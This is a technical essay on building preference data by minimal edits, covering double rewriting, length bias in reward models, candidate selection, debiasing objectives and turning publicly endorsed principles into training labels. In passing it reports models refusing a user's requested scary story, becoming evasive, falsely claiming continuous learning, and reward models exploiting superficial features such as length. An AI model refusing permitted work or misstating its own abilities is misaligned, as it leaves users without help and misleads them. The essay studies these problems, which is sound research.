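The third test measured how helpfulness affects the scores of the reward model ArmoRM, where the true effect is unknown. The researchers changed the mix of answers to increase the correlation between helpfulness and complexity, which should not change the true effect. The naive estimate grew with the correlation, while both rewriting estimates stayed nearly constant. The double-rewrite estimate varied least.

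A developer could run the third kind of test on any attribute, but it detects only errors that come from the source answers. If the reviser always adds words when it adds doubt, the estimate will be wrong by the same amount in every mix and will look stable. The first two tests could have exposed such an error because the true effect was close to zero, but they covered only vowels and length.

The second edit costs little. Reber and colleagues edited 25,000 film reviews twice with a 2024 version of GPT-4o for about $60, or roughly a quarter of a cent per review.

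### Length bias in real reward models

Reber and colleagues then applied RATE to several high-ranking reward models. The naive method gave much larger effects than RATE for length, complexity and helpfulness, and smaller ones for sentiment. The researchers suggest that reward models' well-known bias towards long answers may be mainly an artefact of naive evaluation. The company NCSOFT built one of the models to correct several biases of an earlier model, including length. By RATE's estimate, it reduced the length bias less than the naive comparison implies, and it may have begun to penalise complexity.

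In the eight randomly chosen examples printed for length, the longer version scores 0.019 higher on average by single rewriting and only 0.002 higher by double rewriting. Eight examples can't establish an effect, but they suggest a reason for the difference. When the reviser lengthens a short answer, it adds information, and some of that information survives when it shortens the answer again. Single rewriting counts the added information as part of the effect of length, while double rewriting cancels the part that survives.

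The correlations between reward and length that Singhal and colleagues found are open to the same doubt, because longer answers usually differ from shorter ones in more than length. Bharadwaj and colleagues provide a better comparison, since they used RATE's procedure to create the pairs they showed to judges and people. Four reward models chose the longer version in 60.1% of cases on average, only moderately above an even split, but people chose it in just 33.7%. A reward model can therefore respond weakly to length and still penalize padding too little, if people dislike the padding.

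### What the return trip fails to restore

Double rewriting works only if the second edit returns the answer to its original state. The table shows three of the examples from Reber and colleagues, with ArmoRM scores.

| Attribute and subject | Source | First edit | Second edit | Single-rewrite effect | Double-rewrite effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length: shaking one's limbs after a stretch | 0.113 | 0.127 | 0.138 | +0.013 | −0.011 |
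| Helpfulness: hit songs of the early 2000s | 0.102 | 0.059 | 0.068 | +0.043 | +0.009 |
| Sentiment: bouillabaisse | 0.100 | 0.102 | 0.051 | +0.002 | +0.052 |

The first rewrite lengthened the answer about stretching from about 70 words to about 120, and the second shortened it to about 55, overshooting the original length. The two methods also give different results on whether length helped.

The original answer about songs listed five hits. The unhelpful edit was a single sentence that named no songs. The "helpful" edit of that sentence promised some songs but named none, because the reviser no longer had the list. Double rewriting understates the effect here, since the list was what made the original answer helpful.

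The sentence about bouillabaisse called it a great example of a seafood soup, but the dataset labelled the sentence negative. The first rewrite used "wonderful" and the second "disappointing". Since the original was hardly negative, the second rewrite didn't restore its sentiment. Reber and colleagues also found texts to which the attribute doesn't apply. When asked to change the sentiment of a neutral question about folding clothes and then change it back, GPT-4o produced "annoyingly the same size" and "frustratingly square". They recommend using only data for which the attribute is well defined.

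All three problems could arise with a principle about uncertainty. A reviser that removes the hedges from an answer and then hedges it again might delete the clause "though software may take over much of the work" and later add only "probably". Both edited versions would lack the clause, which keeps the contrast narrow but loses the most informative part of the doubt. An ordinary flat answer that is hedged and then made flat again might become "absolutely guaranteed", like the caricatures among the violating edits. And adding a hedge to a plain fact and then removing it shows nothing about honest uncertainty.

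### Using the two edited versions as a pair

A developer would turn double rewriting into training data by discarding the source and labeling whichever edited version follows the principle as preferred. Because the reviser wrote both versions, punctuation and polish should no longer indicate which one is preferred. This is an inference from RATE, which uses double rewriting only to measure reward models. Bharadwaj and colleagues also used double rewriting to test reward models, but trained them on single rewrites, in which GPT-4o added a flaw such as jargon to the rejected answer and the preferred answer was unchanged. He, Wu and colleagues (2026) cite RATE's correction in *RewardExplainer* and also train on single rewrites of the rejected answer.

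An average that cancels does not make any single pair clean. Suppose the reviser adds a compliment to 30% of its edits, whatever the direction:

| How the pairs are made | Pairs with a compliment on one side only | Where the compliment is |
|---|---|---|
| Source and complying edit | 30% | Always in the preferred answer |
| Two edited versions, compliments independent | 42% | Equally often on each side |
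| Two edited versions, second edit keeps earlier compliments | 21% | Always in the version edited twice |

In the second row, double rewriting makes more pairs unclean ($2\times0.3\times0.7=0.42$), but the compliment no longer predicts the label. That is enough for estimating an average effect. In training, such differences are probably noise that a model can ignore given enough pairs, though they could still mislead it in a small dataset. A person who votes on one pair sees only that pair, so the compliment can still affect their vote.

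The third row is arguably more realistic, because a reviser that changes little will keep what the first edit added, so the version edited twice will have more side effects. Belem and colleagues saw a similar build-up when models repeatedly paraphrased radiology sentences, making the claims steadily more certain. If every source answer breaks the principle, the twice-edited version is always the rejected one, and a model could learn to avoid compliments for no good reason. Starting half the pairs from answers that follow the principle and half from answers that break it would balance the side effects between chosen and rejected answers, as long as they build up equally in both halves.

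Mixing single complying and violating edits, as Crome does, also balances authorship and needs only one edit per pair, but it is likely to fail when the single-rewrite estimator does. For example, the flat answers might come from an old chatbot with untidy formatting and the hedged ones from a new chatbot with tidy formatting. A complying edit tidies the old chatbot's answer, which makes the preferred side tidier. Violating edits to the new chatbot's answers create no opposite difference because those answers were already tidy, so tidiness predicts the label across the dataset. Double rewriting would remove that cue. If all the answers come from one chatbot whose style resembles the reviser's, there is less polish to cancel, and the second edit may not be worth the extra risk of failure.

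### Side effects that depend on the direction

Adding doubt usually lengthens an answer and removing doubt shortens it. Rewriting twice can't cancel this difference, as shown by a hypothetical example in which the accounting answer is rewritten and then rewritten back.

| Version | Text | Words |
|---|---|---|
| Source | "Yes. Firms will still need accountants in ten years, so the degree will lead to a job." | 17 |
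| First edit, adding doubt | "Good question! Probably. Firms will likely still need accountants in ten years, so the degree should lead to a job, though nobody can be certain." | 25 |
| Second edit, removing doubt | "Good question! Yes. Firms will still need accountants in ten years, so the degree will lead to a job." | 19 |

Both edited versions contain the compliment, so it cancels out, but the six extra words in the hedged version do not. One of them, "likely", also appears in the clean edit from earlier sections. The other five add a second hedge that the principle did not require.

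Suppose a reward model gives one point for a compliment, a tenth of a point for every other word, and nothing for doubt itself. The source scores 1.7, the first edit 3.3 and the second edit 2.7. The estimated effect of doubt is therefore 1.6 points with single rewriting and 0.6 with double rewriting, while the clean edit would have raised the score by only 0.1. Neither averaging over more answers nor starting from hedged ones helps, because the hedged version is longer either way. A model trained on such pairs could learn to prefer longer answers, just as it could from single complying edits.

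In RATE's terms, the second assumption fails because $\xi_1$ and $\xi_2$ come from different distributions. Double rewriting also doesn't correct the drift towards certainty that Belem and colleagues found in most models, because that drift changes the target attribute itself.

He and colleagues train a model to explain what a reward model rewards, then test each explanation with two edits. One adds the behaviour to the lower-scoring answer, which should raise its score, and the other removes it from the higher-scoring answer, which should lower that score. Adding worked more often than removing in 21 of the 24 combinations of reward model and explanation method. Even in the most successful combination, adding worked for 65.3% of explanations, removing for 58.6%, and both for only 48.4%. We would expect adding to work more often if editing itself tends to raise scores, since that helps the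 first test and hinders the second. But the difference could also arise because lower-scoring answers have more room to improve, and the comparison doesn't separate the two causes.

A developer can counter a directional side effect once it is known. One feature Bharadwaj and colleagues studied was vagueness, which means making many general claims instead of a few specific ones. Their instruction for making a vague answer specific again asks for a result about as long as the vague version. For the accounting answer, a developer could likewise ask the reviser to keep the second edit as long as the first, but the reviser would then have to fill the space left by the hedges, perhaps with a new claim about accountants. It is safer to ask the reviser to add as few words as possible in the first edit.

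Other directional differences may be harder to anticipate, such as a warmer tone whenever the reviser adds doubt. The developer can look for them by running the classifier test from the previous section on the two edited versions. The second rewrite should have removed differences caused by source style reaching only one side, so any irrelevant feature that still predicts the label probably depends on the direction of the edit or the number of edits. Comparing pairs that began with hedged answers to pairs that began with flat ones would help tell these apart. A difference caused by direction stays with the hedged version in both groups, while one caused by the second edit appears in whichever version was edited twice.

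## Keeping the edit small

Double rewriting cancels side effects after they occur. A developer can also prevent many of them by controlling the reviser's instructions, which words it may change, and which of its attempts is used.

### Before the edit

An instruction to "change nothing else" leaves the reviser to decide what counts as a change. A list of what must stay fixed, such as factual claims, advice, reasons, tone, format and, where the principle allows, length, is more precise. Such a list helps only partly, since neither van Nuenen's request to keep the author's voice nor CLAIR's copying rule prevented substantial changes.

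The list of what to preserve should also include the source's mistakes. He and colleagues instruct their reviser to keep unrelated errors, along with the reasoning, length and style. When the principle is only about doubt, correcting a fact is a collateral change. In one printed example, the prompt is "Why can cattle fly?" and the source answer contains the claim that cattle have "wings or the ability to fly". The edit, meant only to put a direct answer first, adds "No—cattle cannot fly" at the start and leaves the false claim in place. That is the right edit for a minimal contrast, but marking the result as preferred means training on the false claim too. A developer who wants to avoid this should start from better source answers rather than let the reviser repair them.

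The developer can then locate the passage that bears on the principle. He and colleagues have a language model read both answers in a pair and quote, word for word, the short passages that show the behaviour. They keep a pair only if the behaviour is clearly present in one answer and absent or much weaker in the other. The reviser receives the quotations as the places to edit and may change other text only where the answer would otherwise be incoherent.

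They compared this procedure with a direct request for the edit and with a random edit that ignored the behaviour. GPT-5-mini made the edits for 50 pairs of answers. Two judges scored each edit from 1 to 10, giving high scores to edits that added or removed the behaviour and preserved the rest of the answer.

| Type of edit | Judge | Adding the behaviour | Removing the behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
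| Random | GPT-5-mini | 3.17 | 1.82 |
| Direct | GPT-5-mini | 9.38 | 7.97 |
| Guided by quotations | GPT-5-mini | 9.60 | 9.32 |
| Random | GPT-4.1-mini | 3.33 | 4.21 |
| Direct | GPT-4.1-mini | 9.44 | 8.43 |
| Guided by quotations | GPT-4.1-mini | 9.49 | 9.19 |

Nearly all the benefit comes from edits that remove a behaviour, where the guided edits score 1.35 points higher with one judge and 0.76 with the other. This makes sense because the model can quote the behaviour when it is present, but can at best point to where new text should go when it is absent. For the principle about uncertainty, quotations should therefore help more with deleting hedges than with adding a doubt the answer never mentions.

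The experiment doesn't show how much of the gain comes from the quotations. The guided method also discarded the unsuitable cases, so its lead could be partly due to an easier set of edits. GPT-5-mini judged its own work, although the second judge ranked the methods in the same order. A single score for success and preservation can also hide side effects. In one printed edit, the reviser was supposed to ask the user which type of wave they meant, but it deleted an existing question about waves on the moon to make room.

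### Replacing passages

Even with quotations, He and colleagues' reviser could alter text outside the quoted passages. A stricter method is to ask the reviser only for replacements and have an ordinary program insert them. The rest of the answer then stays identical, even if the reviser is unreliable at copying.

In the flat accounting answer, the passages to mark are "Yes", "will still need" and "will lead". Each marked passage has to be long enough to occur only once in the answer. "Will" occurs twice, so a program replacing it with "should" could change the wrong one or both. A program can also check that each quotation occurs in the answer, which catches the reviser's misquotations.

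This method doesn't guarantee an edit free of unrelated changes, since a reviser can still add a compliment when it replaces "Yes". It also doesn't suit every principle. "The AI should give the main argument against its own advice" requires inserting text rather than replacing it, and the new argument may conflict with a later sentence that the reviser isn't allowed to change. When that happens, the developer can let the reviser request one more passage to edit, and count these requests.

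Telling a model to work this way is much weaker than enforcing it. The baseline in *Macro* prompts a model to identify the most important words in a sentence, find replacements and substitute them. For English sentences, the average edit distance was still 23 to 73% of the source's length, depending on the model and dataset. The task was to change the sentence's topic, which may need more new words than adding a hedge. But the model wrote the edited sentence itself, so nothing prevented it from changing other words.

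### Choosing among candidates

Revisers vary from one attempt to the next, so a developer can generate several edits and keep the best. The whole procedure fits in a few lines:

```
make_edit(source, principle, fixed_items, limit, n):
    passages = locate(source, principle)
    if there are no passages: return nothing
    repeat n times:
        replacements = revise(source, principle, fixed_items, passages)
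        add substitute(source, passages, replacements) to candidates
    keep each candidate that
        follows the principle,
        preserves the fixed items, and
        has distance(source, candidate) / length(source) <= limit
    if no candidate is left: log the failure and return nothing
    return the remaining candidate with the smallest distance
```

The table shows five invented candidates for the accounting answer, with a limit of 0.3 and distances in words.

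| "Yes" becomes | "will still need" becomes | "will lead" becomes | Distance | Divided by length | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Probably" | unchanged | unchanged | 1 | 0.06 | Rejected, because two flat forecasts remain |
| "Probably" | "will likely still need" | "should lead" | 3 | 0.18 | Kept |
| "Probably" | "will likely still need" | "should quickly lead" | 4 | 0.24 | Rejected for the new claim about speed |
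| "I'm not certain" | "will probably still need" | "should lead" | 5 | 0.29 | Passes, but is further from the source |
| "What a thoughtful question! Probably" | "will likely still need" | "should lead" | 7 | 0.41 | Rejected for exceeding the limit |

The tests have to come before choosing the closest candidate, because an unchanged copy would be the closest of all. *RePair* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar procedure to train systems that match images with captions. It confirms that a wrong match is a real error before editing it, generates several corrected versions and keeps the one whose embedding is most similar to the original. Its selection formula ranks candidates by similarity alone and relies on the editing instruction to correct the error. That would be risky with a principle about uncertainty, because the first candidate in the table would be chosen.

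Choosing the closest candidate also magnifies the effect of the judge's mistakes. Suppose that half of all candidates follow the principle, and that the judge passes all of these but also passes 20% of the others. With one candidate per source, about 17% of the accepted edits are failures ($0.1/0.6$). With five candidates, the chance that the judge passes at least one failure is $1-0.9^5$, or about 41%. Failures tend to be closer to the source because they changed too little. If they are always closer, a failure is chosen whenever the judge passes one, so generating more candidates makes the dataset worse. A developer should therefore use a strict test for success and have people check the chosen edits, not just a sample of all candidates.

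### Training the reviser to stay close

Instead of filtering every batch, a developer can train the reviser to make small, successful edits. *Macro* does this for a different task, in which a model classifies a sentence by topic and then edits the sentence so that its own classification changes to a chosen label. The model first writes several edits of each sentence. With $y$ for the source and $y'$ for an edit, each edit receives the score

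$$S(y,y')=w_1\,S_{\text{success}}+w_2\,S_{\text{margin}}+w_3\Big(1-\frac{d(y,y')}{|y|}\Big).$$

- $S_{\text{success}}$ is 1 if the model now predicts the chosen label and 0 otherwise.
- $S_{\text{margin}}$ lies between 0 and 1. After a success, it measures how strongly the model favours the new label over the old one. After a failure, it measures how far the model's support for the old label has dropped.
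- The last term measures closeness, where $d$ is the edit distance and $|y|$ the length of the source. It is negative if the distance exceeds that length.
- The weights $w_1$ and $w_3$ are 1, and $w_2$ ranges from 0.5 to 2 depending on the model and dataset.

The edit with the highest score becomes the preferred answer and the one with the lowest score the rejected answer, and DPO trains the model on the pair. Because the score is a sum, an edit that fails to follow the principle can make up for it by staying close to the original. If we leave out the margin, the clean accounting edit scores $1+0.82=1.82$ and an unchanged copy scores 1. The original over-edited version, which adds a compliment and a referral to a career adviser, scores only $1-0.24=0.76$, so the copy outranks an edit that follows the principle. *Macro* prevents this by always making an exact copy the rejected answer, but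 its rule doesn't cover near-copies. The edit that changes only "Yes" scores 0.94, so it also outranks the over-edited version.

The experiments covered four open models with 4 to 12 billion parameters, seven languages and two datasets. Compared with the baseline prompt, training raised the success rate by 12.55% on average, in relative terms, and embedding similarity by 3.13%. *Macro*'s success rate was only 1.3% higher than that of a copy trained only to imitate the preferred edits, but its edits were 3.5% more similar to their sources. Training on both edits therefore helped mainly by keeping the results closer to their sources. It also cut unchanged copies by 58%, compared with 20% for imitation.

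The evidence that edits became smaller is weaker than these averages suggest, because the averages measure similarity between embeddings. Measured by edit distance, which the training score uses, edits became larger in 22 of the 56 combinations of model, language and dataset, including all eight for Chinese. No human raters evaluated the edits.

Removing either term from the score shows why both are needed. When the success term was removed, Qwen3-8B's success rate fell by 11.65 percentage points, though its edits were closer to the source. Removing the closeness term raised the success rate but made the edits much larger.

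A developer could use the same method for principles by replacing the classifier with a judge, but this would be riskier. In *Macro*, an edit succeeds by definition if the model's classification changes, whereas a judge only estimates whether an edit succeeded. Training would therefore reward any wording that satisfies the judge, whether or not the behavior shown in the answer has changed.

### What tight limits cost

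If the limit is too tight, the reviser may insert a keyword that suggests the right behaviour without producing it. A limit of 0.3 allows five word operations in the 17-word accounting answer. A reviser could try to satisfy the principle about counter-arguments by changing "Yes" to "Yes, despite some risks". A lenient judge might accept this, although it mentions a drawback without giving an argument. A model trained on many such pairs would learn to add the phrase without giving a counter-argument.

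If the success test is strict as well, no candidate passes and the pair disappears. *Macro* discards every sentence for which none of the sampled edits succeeds. Applied to principles, such a rule would skew the dataset in several ways:

- **Principles:** Those that need a few different words survive more often than those that need a new argument or a different recommendation.
- **Answer length:** A required sentence of 15 words is 88% of a 17-word answer but 5% of a 300-word one, so a single limit removes short answers.
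- **Severity:** An answer that is overconfident in every sentence needs more changes than one with a single flat claim, so the worst violations are the most likely to drop out.

The last loss is probably the most harmful, because those answers are the ones a chatbot most needs to learn to avoid. A separate limit for each principle would help. To set it, a few people could edit perhaps twenty answers by hand, and the developer could allow the reviser somewhat more change than the human editors needed. Reporting how many pairs are kept for each principle and topic would also help. If only a tenth are kept for one principle, a person should read the rejected edits before anyone concludes that the method doesn't suit that principle.

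### Balancing the dataset

Some differences will remain because the principle requires them. If complying answers are usually longer, a developer can at least stop length from predicting the label across the dataset. Suppose the preferred answer is longer in 900 of 1,000 pairs. Keeping the other 100 pairs and a random 100 of the 900 makes the preferred answer longer in exactly half the pairs, but discards four fifths of the data. Giving each of the rarer pairs nine times the weight keeps all the data, but reduces the effective sample size to about 360 pairs ($1800^2/9000$).

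Neither method works if the preferred answer is always longer. The developer then has to create pairs in which it isn't, for example by asking for violating edits that use wordy expressions of certainty such as "there is no doubt that". The developer can also add a neutral sentence to some of the rejected answers, which balances the length but introduces an unrelated difference in content.

Balancing can remove the correlation between a measured feature, such as length, and the label, but the responses in each pair still differ in that feature. It also leaves other features that tend to accompany length.

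A developer can also add pairs that teach a reward model to ignore a feature. Crome does this with neutral pairs labelled as ties. He et al. instead took ordinary preference pairs and inserted an unwanted trait, such as padding or a more polished style, into the rejected answer. They kept a pair only if the trait was present and the preferred answer was still better. They trained three existing reward models on these pairs and compared them with copies trained on the same amount of ordinary preference data. The table gives average accuracy across the three models.

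| Reward models | RewardHackBench | JudgeBiasBench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before further training | 72.5% | 69.1% | 64.3% |
| After training on ordinary pairs | 76.2% | 70.5% | 64.2% |
| After training on pairs with inserted traits | 78.2% | 73.9% | 64.3% |

The first two benchmarks test resistance to superficial features, and the third tests general judgement. The inserted traits helped without reducing general accuracy, although ordinary extra training accounts for about two thirds of the gain on RewardHackBench.

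One of the six traits that He and colleagues identified is credibility gained through precise statements of uncertainty. Their example adds "roughly 80–90% confidence" to a forecast that gave no basis for those figures. Penalising invented precision is reasonable, but a reward model trained on such examples might also penalise honest doubt. A developer whose principle is about uncertainty should leave that trait out, or include pairs in which a justified statement of doubt is preferred.

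### Adjusting the training objective

Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026), in *BA-DPO*, leave the pairs as they are and change the loss. Their method, bias-adjusted DPO, was designed for human annotators who share a preference for some irrelevant attribute. The developer declares the attribute, and the loss includes an estimate of how far it influenced the labels. With $r_w$ and $r_l$ as before for the scaled changes in log-probability of the preferred and rejected answers, the simplest version of the loss for one pair is

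$$L_{\text{BA-DPO}}=-\log\sigma\big(r_w-r_l+b\,(\delta_w-\delta_l)\big).$$

Here $\delta_w$ is 1 if the preferred answer has the declared attribute and 0 if it doesn't, $\delta_l$ is defined the same way for the rejected answer, and $b$ is a single number learned along with the model. If both answers have the attribute or both lack it, the extra term is zero and the loss is the ordinary DPO loss.

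The size of each training step is proportional to the weight $\sigma(-(r_w-r_l)-b(\delta_w-\delta_l))$. At the start, $r_w$ and $r_l$ are zero, so ordinary DPO gives every pair a weight of 0.5. If the attribute is length and $b$ is 0.8, a pair's weight is about 0.31 when the longer answer won, because length already explains part of the result, and about 0.69 when the shorter answer won.

Ferrara and colleagues first tested the method with a planted bias. They signed answers with first names that signalled gender and race, and simulated 60 annotators who on average favoured certain names. In the smaller of two models, DPO raised the probability of signing with a woman's name from 0.50 to 0.96. Bias-adjusted DPO removed 81 to 95% of such shifts across both attributes and both models.

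They then used the judgements of 227 real annotators and declared length as the bias, counting an answer as long if it had at least 1.5 times as many words as the other answer in the pair. The table compares the single-parameter version with DPO and two earlier corrections for length. The gap is the difference between how well a model predicts the annotators' choices on pairs that differ in length and how well it predicts them on pairs that don't. A positive gap suggests that the model has absorbed the bias, and a negative one that it has overcorrected.

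| Method | Tokens per answer, 0.5B model | Gap, 0.5B model | Tokens per answer, 8B model | Gap, 8B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 289 | – | 310 | – |
| DPO | 385 | 0.126 | 378 | 0.095 |
| Bias-adjusted DPO | 341 | 0.019 | 344 | 0.034 |
| R-DPO | 311 | −0.040 | 317 | −0.038 |
| SamPO | 421 | 0.088 | 383 | 0.061 |

Bias-adjusted DPO removed about half of the added length. This partial reduction may be acceptable, since a longer answer is sometimes better, and the small gap suggests that much of the bias had gone. R-DPO removed more of the added length, but the resulting models favoured the shorter answer. At its published strength, it cut the smaller model's answers to 138 tokens and increased their use of formatting, so suppressing one feature can increase another.

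Undeclared attributes are a problem for bias-adjusted DPO too. When Ferrara and colleagues declared only one of the two planted biases, the model kept the other and part of the declared one. For the over-edited accounting answer, declaring length would not correct for the compliment.

The labels also can't show how much of the preference for an attribute is bias. If $b$ falls and the reward for the attribute rises by the same amount, every predicted choice stays the same, so the data fit "length is good" and "annotators like length" equally well. By default, training starts with $b$ at zero and the model ends up near its original rate of the attribute, but the developer can set a different target. If the principle requires extra words, someone has to decide how many are legitimate.

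The clean accounting edit has 18 words and the source has 17, a ratio far below the factor of 1.5, so the adjustment would not correct for a consistent one-word difference that a model could still exploit. A developer could use the difference in word count as the attribute instead, because the method allows continuous attributes, though the experiments used only yes-or-no ones. More seriously, $b$ has no finite best value if the answer with the attribute wins every time. As $b$ grows, the weight on every pair shrinks towards zero, and the model learns less about expressing doubt. So the adjustment, like balancing, needs some pairs in which the shorter answer complies.

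A developer with a finished reward model can correct that model instead. *BIASREDUCER* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) changes only the last layer, which turns an internal representation of the answer into a score. It uses edited answers to find how attributes such as length, confidence and flattery appear in that representation, then reduces the score's dependence on them. Edits also introduce changes unrelated to the attribute, so the method reserves one dimension for what different kinds of rewrite have in common. For two attributes, it also subtracts the effect of a control rewrite. When several corrections were combined, removing the reserved dimension made the average gains slightly smaller, but one of the five reward models did better without it on all three benchmarks.

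On a benchmark where the better answer has the plainer style, this version raised average accuracy by 8.3 points, compared with 2.0 for further training on edited pairs. On a set of human votes, the gains were 18.0 and 4.2 points. However, Liu and colleagues kept only pairs in which people had preferred the shorter answer, so a reward model that always chose the shorter answer would score 100%. We therefore can't tell from this test whether the length bias was corrected or reversed.

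## Whether the edited answer means what people endorsed

A pair can have a small edit, no stray compliment and balanced lengths, and still carry the wrong label. The developer marks the complying side as preferred because the reviser had instructions to comply, not because anyone compared the two answers and chose it. If the principle came from a public consultation, the label stands in for the views of the people who endorsed it. That makes three assumptions:

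1. The reviser understood the principle as its supporters did.
2. The edit put that understanding into practice.
3. People who support the general statement would prefer this particular answer to the other one.

The checks in earlier sections mostly test whether the edit worked. They provide little evidence about whether the reviser and the supporters had the same thing in mind, or whether the supporters would want the result. Even if each of the three assumptions held for 90% of pairs, independently of the others, all three would hold for only 73% ($0.9^3$). Some of the remaining labels would be correct by chance, but the developer wouldn't know which.

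### Two readings of one principle

"The AI should say when it is unsure" sounds clear until someone has to apply it. One reading is that the AI should still answer but mark its doubtful claims as doubtful. Another is that it should say it doesn't know and stop there. The flat accounting answer then has two quite different edits:

| Reading | Edited answer |
|---|---|
| Answer, but mark the doubt | "Probably. Firms will likely still need accountants in ten years, so the degree should lead to a job." |
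| Do not guess | "I'm not sure whether the degree will still lead to a job in ten years." |

Both edits follow the principle. A judge would probably pass both, and both would get the same label against the flat answer. But a model trained on many pairs of the first kind learns to hedge its forecasts, while a model trained on the second kind learns to withhold them. Someone who endorsed the statement because chatbots invent facts might welcome the second model, but a student who wanted a candid estimate would find it useless.

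The statement also doesn't specify how unsure the AI has to be before it hedges. A reviser that hedges every claim that isn't certain will edit far more sentences than one that hedges only claims that could easily be wrong.

### From public statements to training principles

*Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes the best-documented attempt to train a model on publicly chosen principles, which shows how such differences arise and disappear. Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit research organisation, asked about 1,000 US adults to vote on short statements about how an AI should behave. Participants voted "Agree", "Disagree" or "Pass / Unsure" on Polis, an online platform, and could add their own statements. After the researchers removed duplicates and unusable entries, 275 statements remained.

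The researchers ranked the statements by a measure called group-aware consensus. Polis sorts participants into opinion groups by how they vote, and in this case it found two. For a statement $s$ and the set of groups $G$, the measure is

$$\text{GAC}(s)=\prod_{g\in G}P(\text{agree}\mid g,s),$$

where $P(\text{agree}\mid g,s)$ is the estimated probability that a random member of group $g$ agrees with the statement. The cut-off was 0.723, which a statement reaches if about 85% of each group agrees. Unanimous support in one group and 50% in the other gives only 0.5. The researchers chose the cut-off so that the public list would contain 95 distinct ideas, the same number as Anthropic's own constitution.

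*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes the process as a kind of majority rule. Multiplying the groups' support protects a group that votes differently as a bloc, but does less for a minority spread across both groups.

After the vote, three researchers merged similar statements and reworded the results to begin "Choose the response that", the form that Constitutional AI uses when a judge compares two answers. This produced 75 principles. The researchers tried to change as little as possible, but the wording still shifted:

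| What participants voted on | What the judge received | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| The AI should "never provide information unless it's very confident about its validity" | Choose the response "least likely to provide information without high confidence" in its validity | A fixed limit became a comparison |
| The AI should have the option to ask for clarification if unsure of the question; it should always ask questions to understand what is required | Choose the response that asks for clarification if unsure of the question, or to understand it better | The difference between "may" and "always" disappeared |
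| The AI should "perhaps" warn users to do outside research; it should stay objective and encourage users to look at other sources | Choose the response that "most encourages" the user to look to other sources | A tentative suggestion became something to maximise |

Participants never voted on the merged and reworded versions. The first statement in the table was originally one of 21 examples that the researchers, not the participants, supplied to start the voting.

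The list also has separate principles for several ideas about uncertainty. Besides the high-confidence principle, it includes one about representing the AI as not having definite answers to everything. A reviser could satisfy the latter just by adding "I don't have definite answers to everything" to the flat accounting answer. The high-confidence principle favours withholding the forecast. Neither principle clearly favours the clean edit, which gives the forecast and marks it as doubtful.

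Turning a rule into a comparison removes the point at which an answer has done enough. An answer that admits its doubt satisfies "The AI should say when it is unsure", but under "Choose the response that most admits doubt", an answer with two caveats beats an answer with one. Editing has an advantage here because the reviser can receive the public's sentence word for word.

Huang and colleagues trained one model on the public principles and another on Anthropic's, keeping everything else the same. The public model showed less social bias in all nine categories of BBQ, but the researchers had no direct test of whether it followed its principles. *C3AI* (2025) observes that the extent to which such a model follows a specific principle had yet to be investigated. Some of the printed outputs give reason for doubt:

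- **Confidence:** Asked whether it agreed with the principle about high confidence, the public model endorsed accuracy in general. It then added that withholding or qualifying information because of lower confidence "could limit transparency and meaningful exchange". Huang and colleagues count this as agreement, although the second sentence argues against the principle.
- **Learning:** One principle favours the response that "most indicates learning from mistakes and improvement". Asked whether it could learn new things, the public model replied "Absolutely!" and claimed to be learning continuously. The other model said that its knowledge was fixed by its initial training. People who want an AI to learn from its mistakes presumably want it to improve, not just to claim that it does.
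- **Fear:** Another principle favours the response that is "least scary". The public model refused to write a scary story that the user had asked for. Some supporters may have wanted that, but others were probably thinking of an AI that threatens people.

The researchers wrote prompts to bring out differences between the two models, so these outputs don't show how often such problems occur. In the last two cases, the model did roughly what the reworded principle asks, but it is unclear whether the principle's supporters would have chosen the result. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that people may agree on a principle but disagree on how to apply it. They suggest showing participants examples of model behaviour, which edited pairs could supply.

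### General and specific principles

A more specific principle leaves less for the reviser to interpret. Kundu, Bai and colleagues (2023) tested how much a model could work out from a very general principle in *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI*. They wanted reward models to penalise five traits in a chatbot's answers: stated desires for power, self-preservation, self-replication and its own identity, and a tendency to seek risk.

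In the researchers' most controlled comparison, a language model labelled the same pairs of answers under two sets of principles. One set targeted each trait by name, and the other consisted of nine ways of asking which answer was best for humanity. The researchers trained a reward model on each set of labels, so any difference between the two models came from the principles.

With 175 billion parameters, the general version came close to the specific one on some traits. It did worst on identity, where it preferred the harmless answer only about 60% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. Kundu and colleagues suggest that the link between an AI's sense of identity and the good of humanity is harder to see. The general principles also seemed to work only at the largest model size. Today's models would probably do better, but a more capable model can still fill in what a general principle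 leaves open with a view that the principle's supporters don't share.

A chatbot trained only on the general principle, with no data on helpfulness, eventually became evasive. Few people who want AI to benefit humanity want evasive answers. Kundu and colleagues also warn that a very short constitution leaves important moral questions to an opaque model.

In a public consultation, general statements may attract wide support partly because they leave out the cases on which their supporters would disagree. Spelling out those cases gives the reviser better guidance but may divide their supporters.

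### Starting from people's reasons

People's reasons for their choices can show which reading they had in mind. *Beyond Preferences* (Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel et al., 2026) gives an example from HelpSteer2, a dataset in which annotators explained their preferences. A user writes, "I have a flurk in my glooben!" In both answers, the assistant says it doesn't understand and asks for clarification. The annotators preferred the longer answer, and their comments were about tone. They found the shorter one dismissive because it asked the user to rephrase "in English". Without those comments, a reader might assume they preferred the longer answer for its detail.

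*Beyond Preferences* uses a language model to turn such reasons into general principles. It does the same with statements from PRISM, a survey that asked people what values an AI should follow. It then groups similar principles, summarises each group and keeps the best. It judges principles drawn from reasons by how well they predict the annotators' choices, and those drawn from values by how close in meaning the statements in each group are, which is a rough stand-in for consensus.

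The rewriting can still lose some of the meaning. One example in the researchers' prompt starts with the wish that AI systems "should clearly say when they are unsure". The model answer shortens this to "acknowledge uncertainty" and combines it with a ban on making things up. A general disclaimer at the end of an answer would satisfy the shortened version without making clear when the AI is unsure.

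To train a model on the finished principles, the researchers first used critique and revision. The critique must list the changes required under one principle, and the revision prompt tells the model to improve the answer "using ONLY the specific critique below". This is close to what a minimal edit needs, because a developer can compare each change with the list. But the same prompt also asks for an answer that refuses unsafe requests and is short and clear, so a model that follows it could cut or refuse something the critique never mentioned.

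The experiment doesn't show how well the restriction worked, because Bell and colleagues didn't measure how much of each original answer the revisions kept. They trained a model to imitate the revisions. Each DPO pair consisted of two new answers to the same prompt, and a judge picked the one that better fitted a randomly chosen principle.

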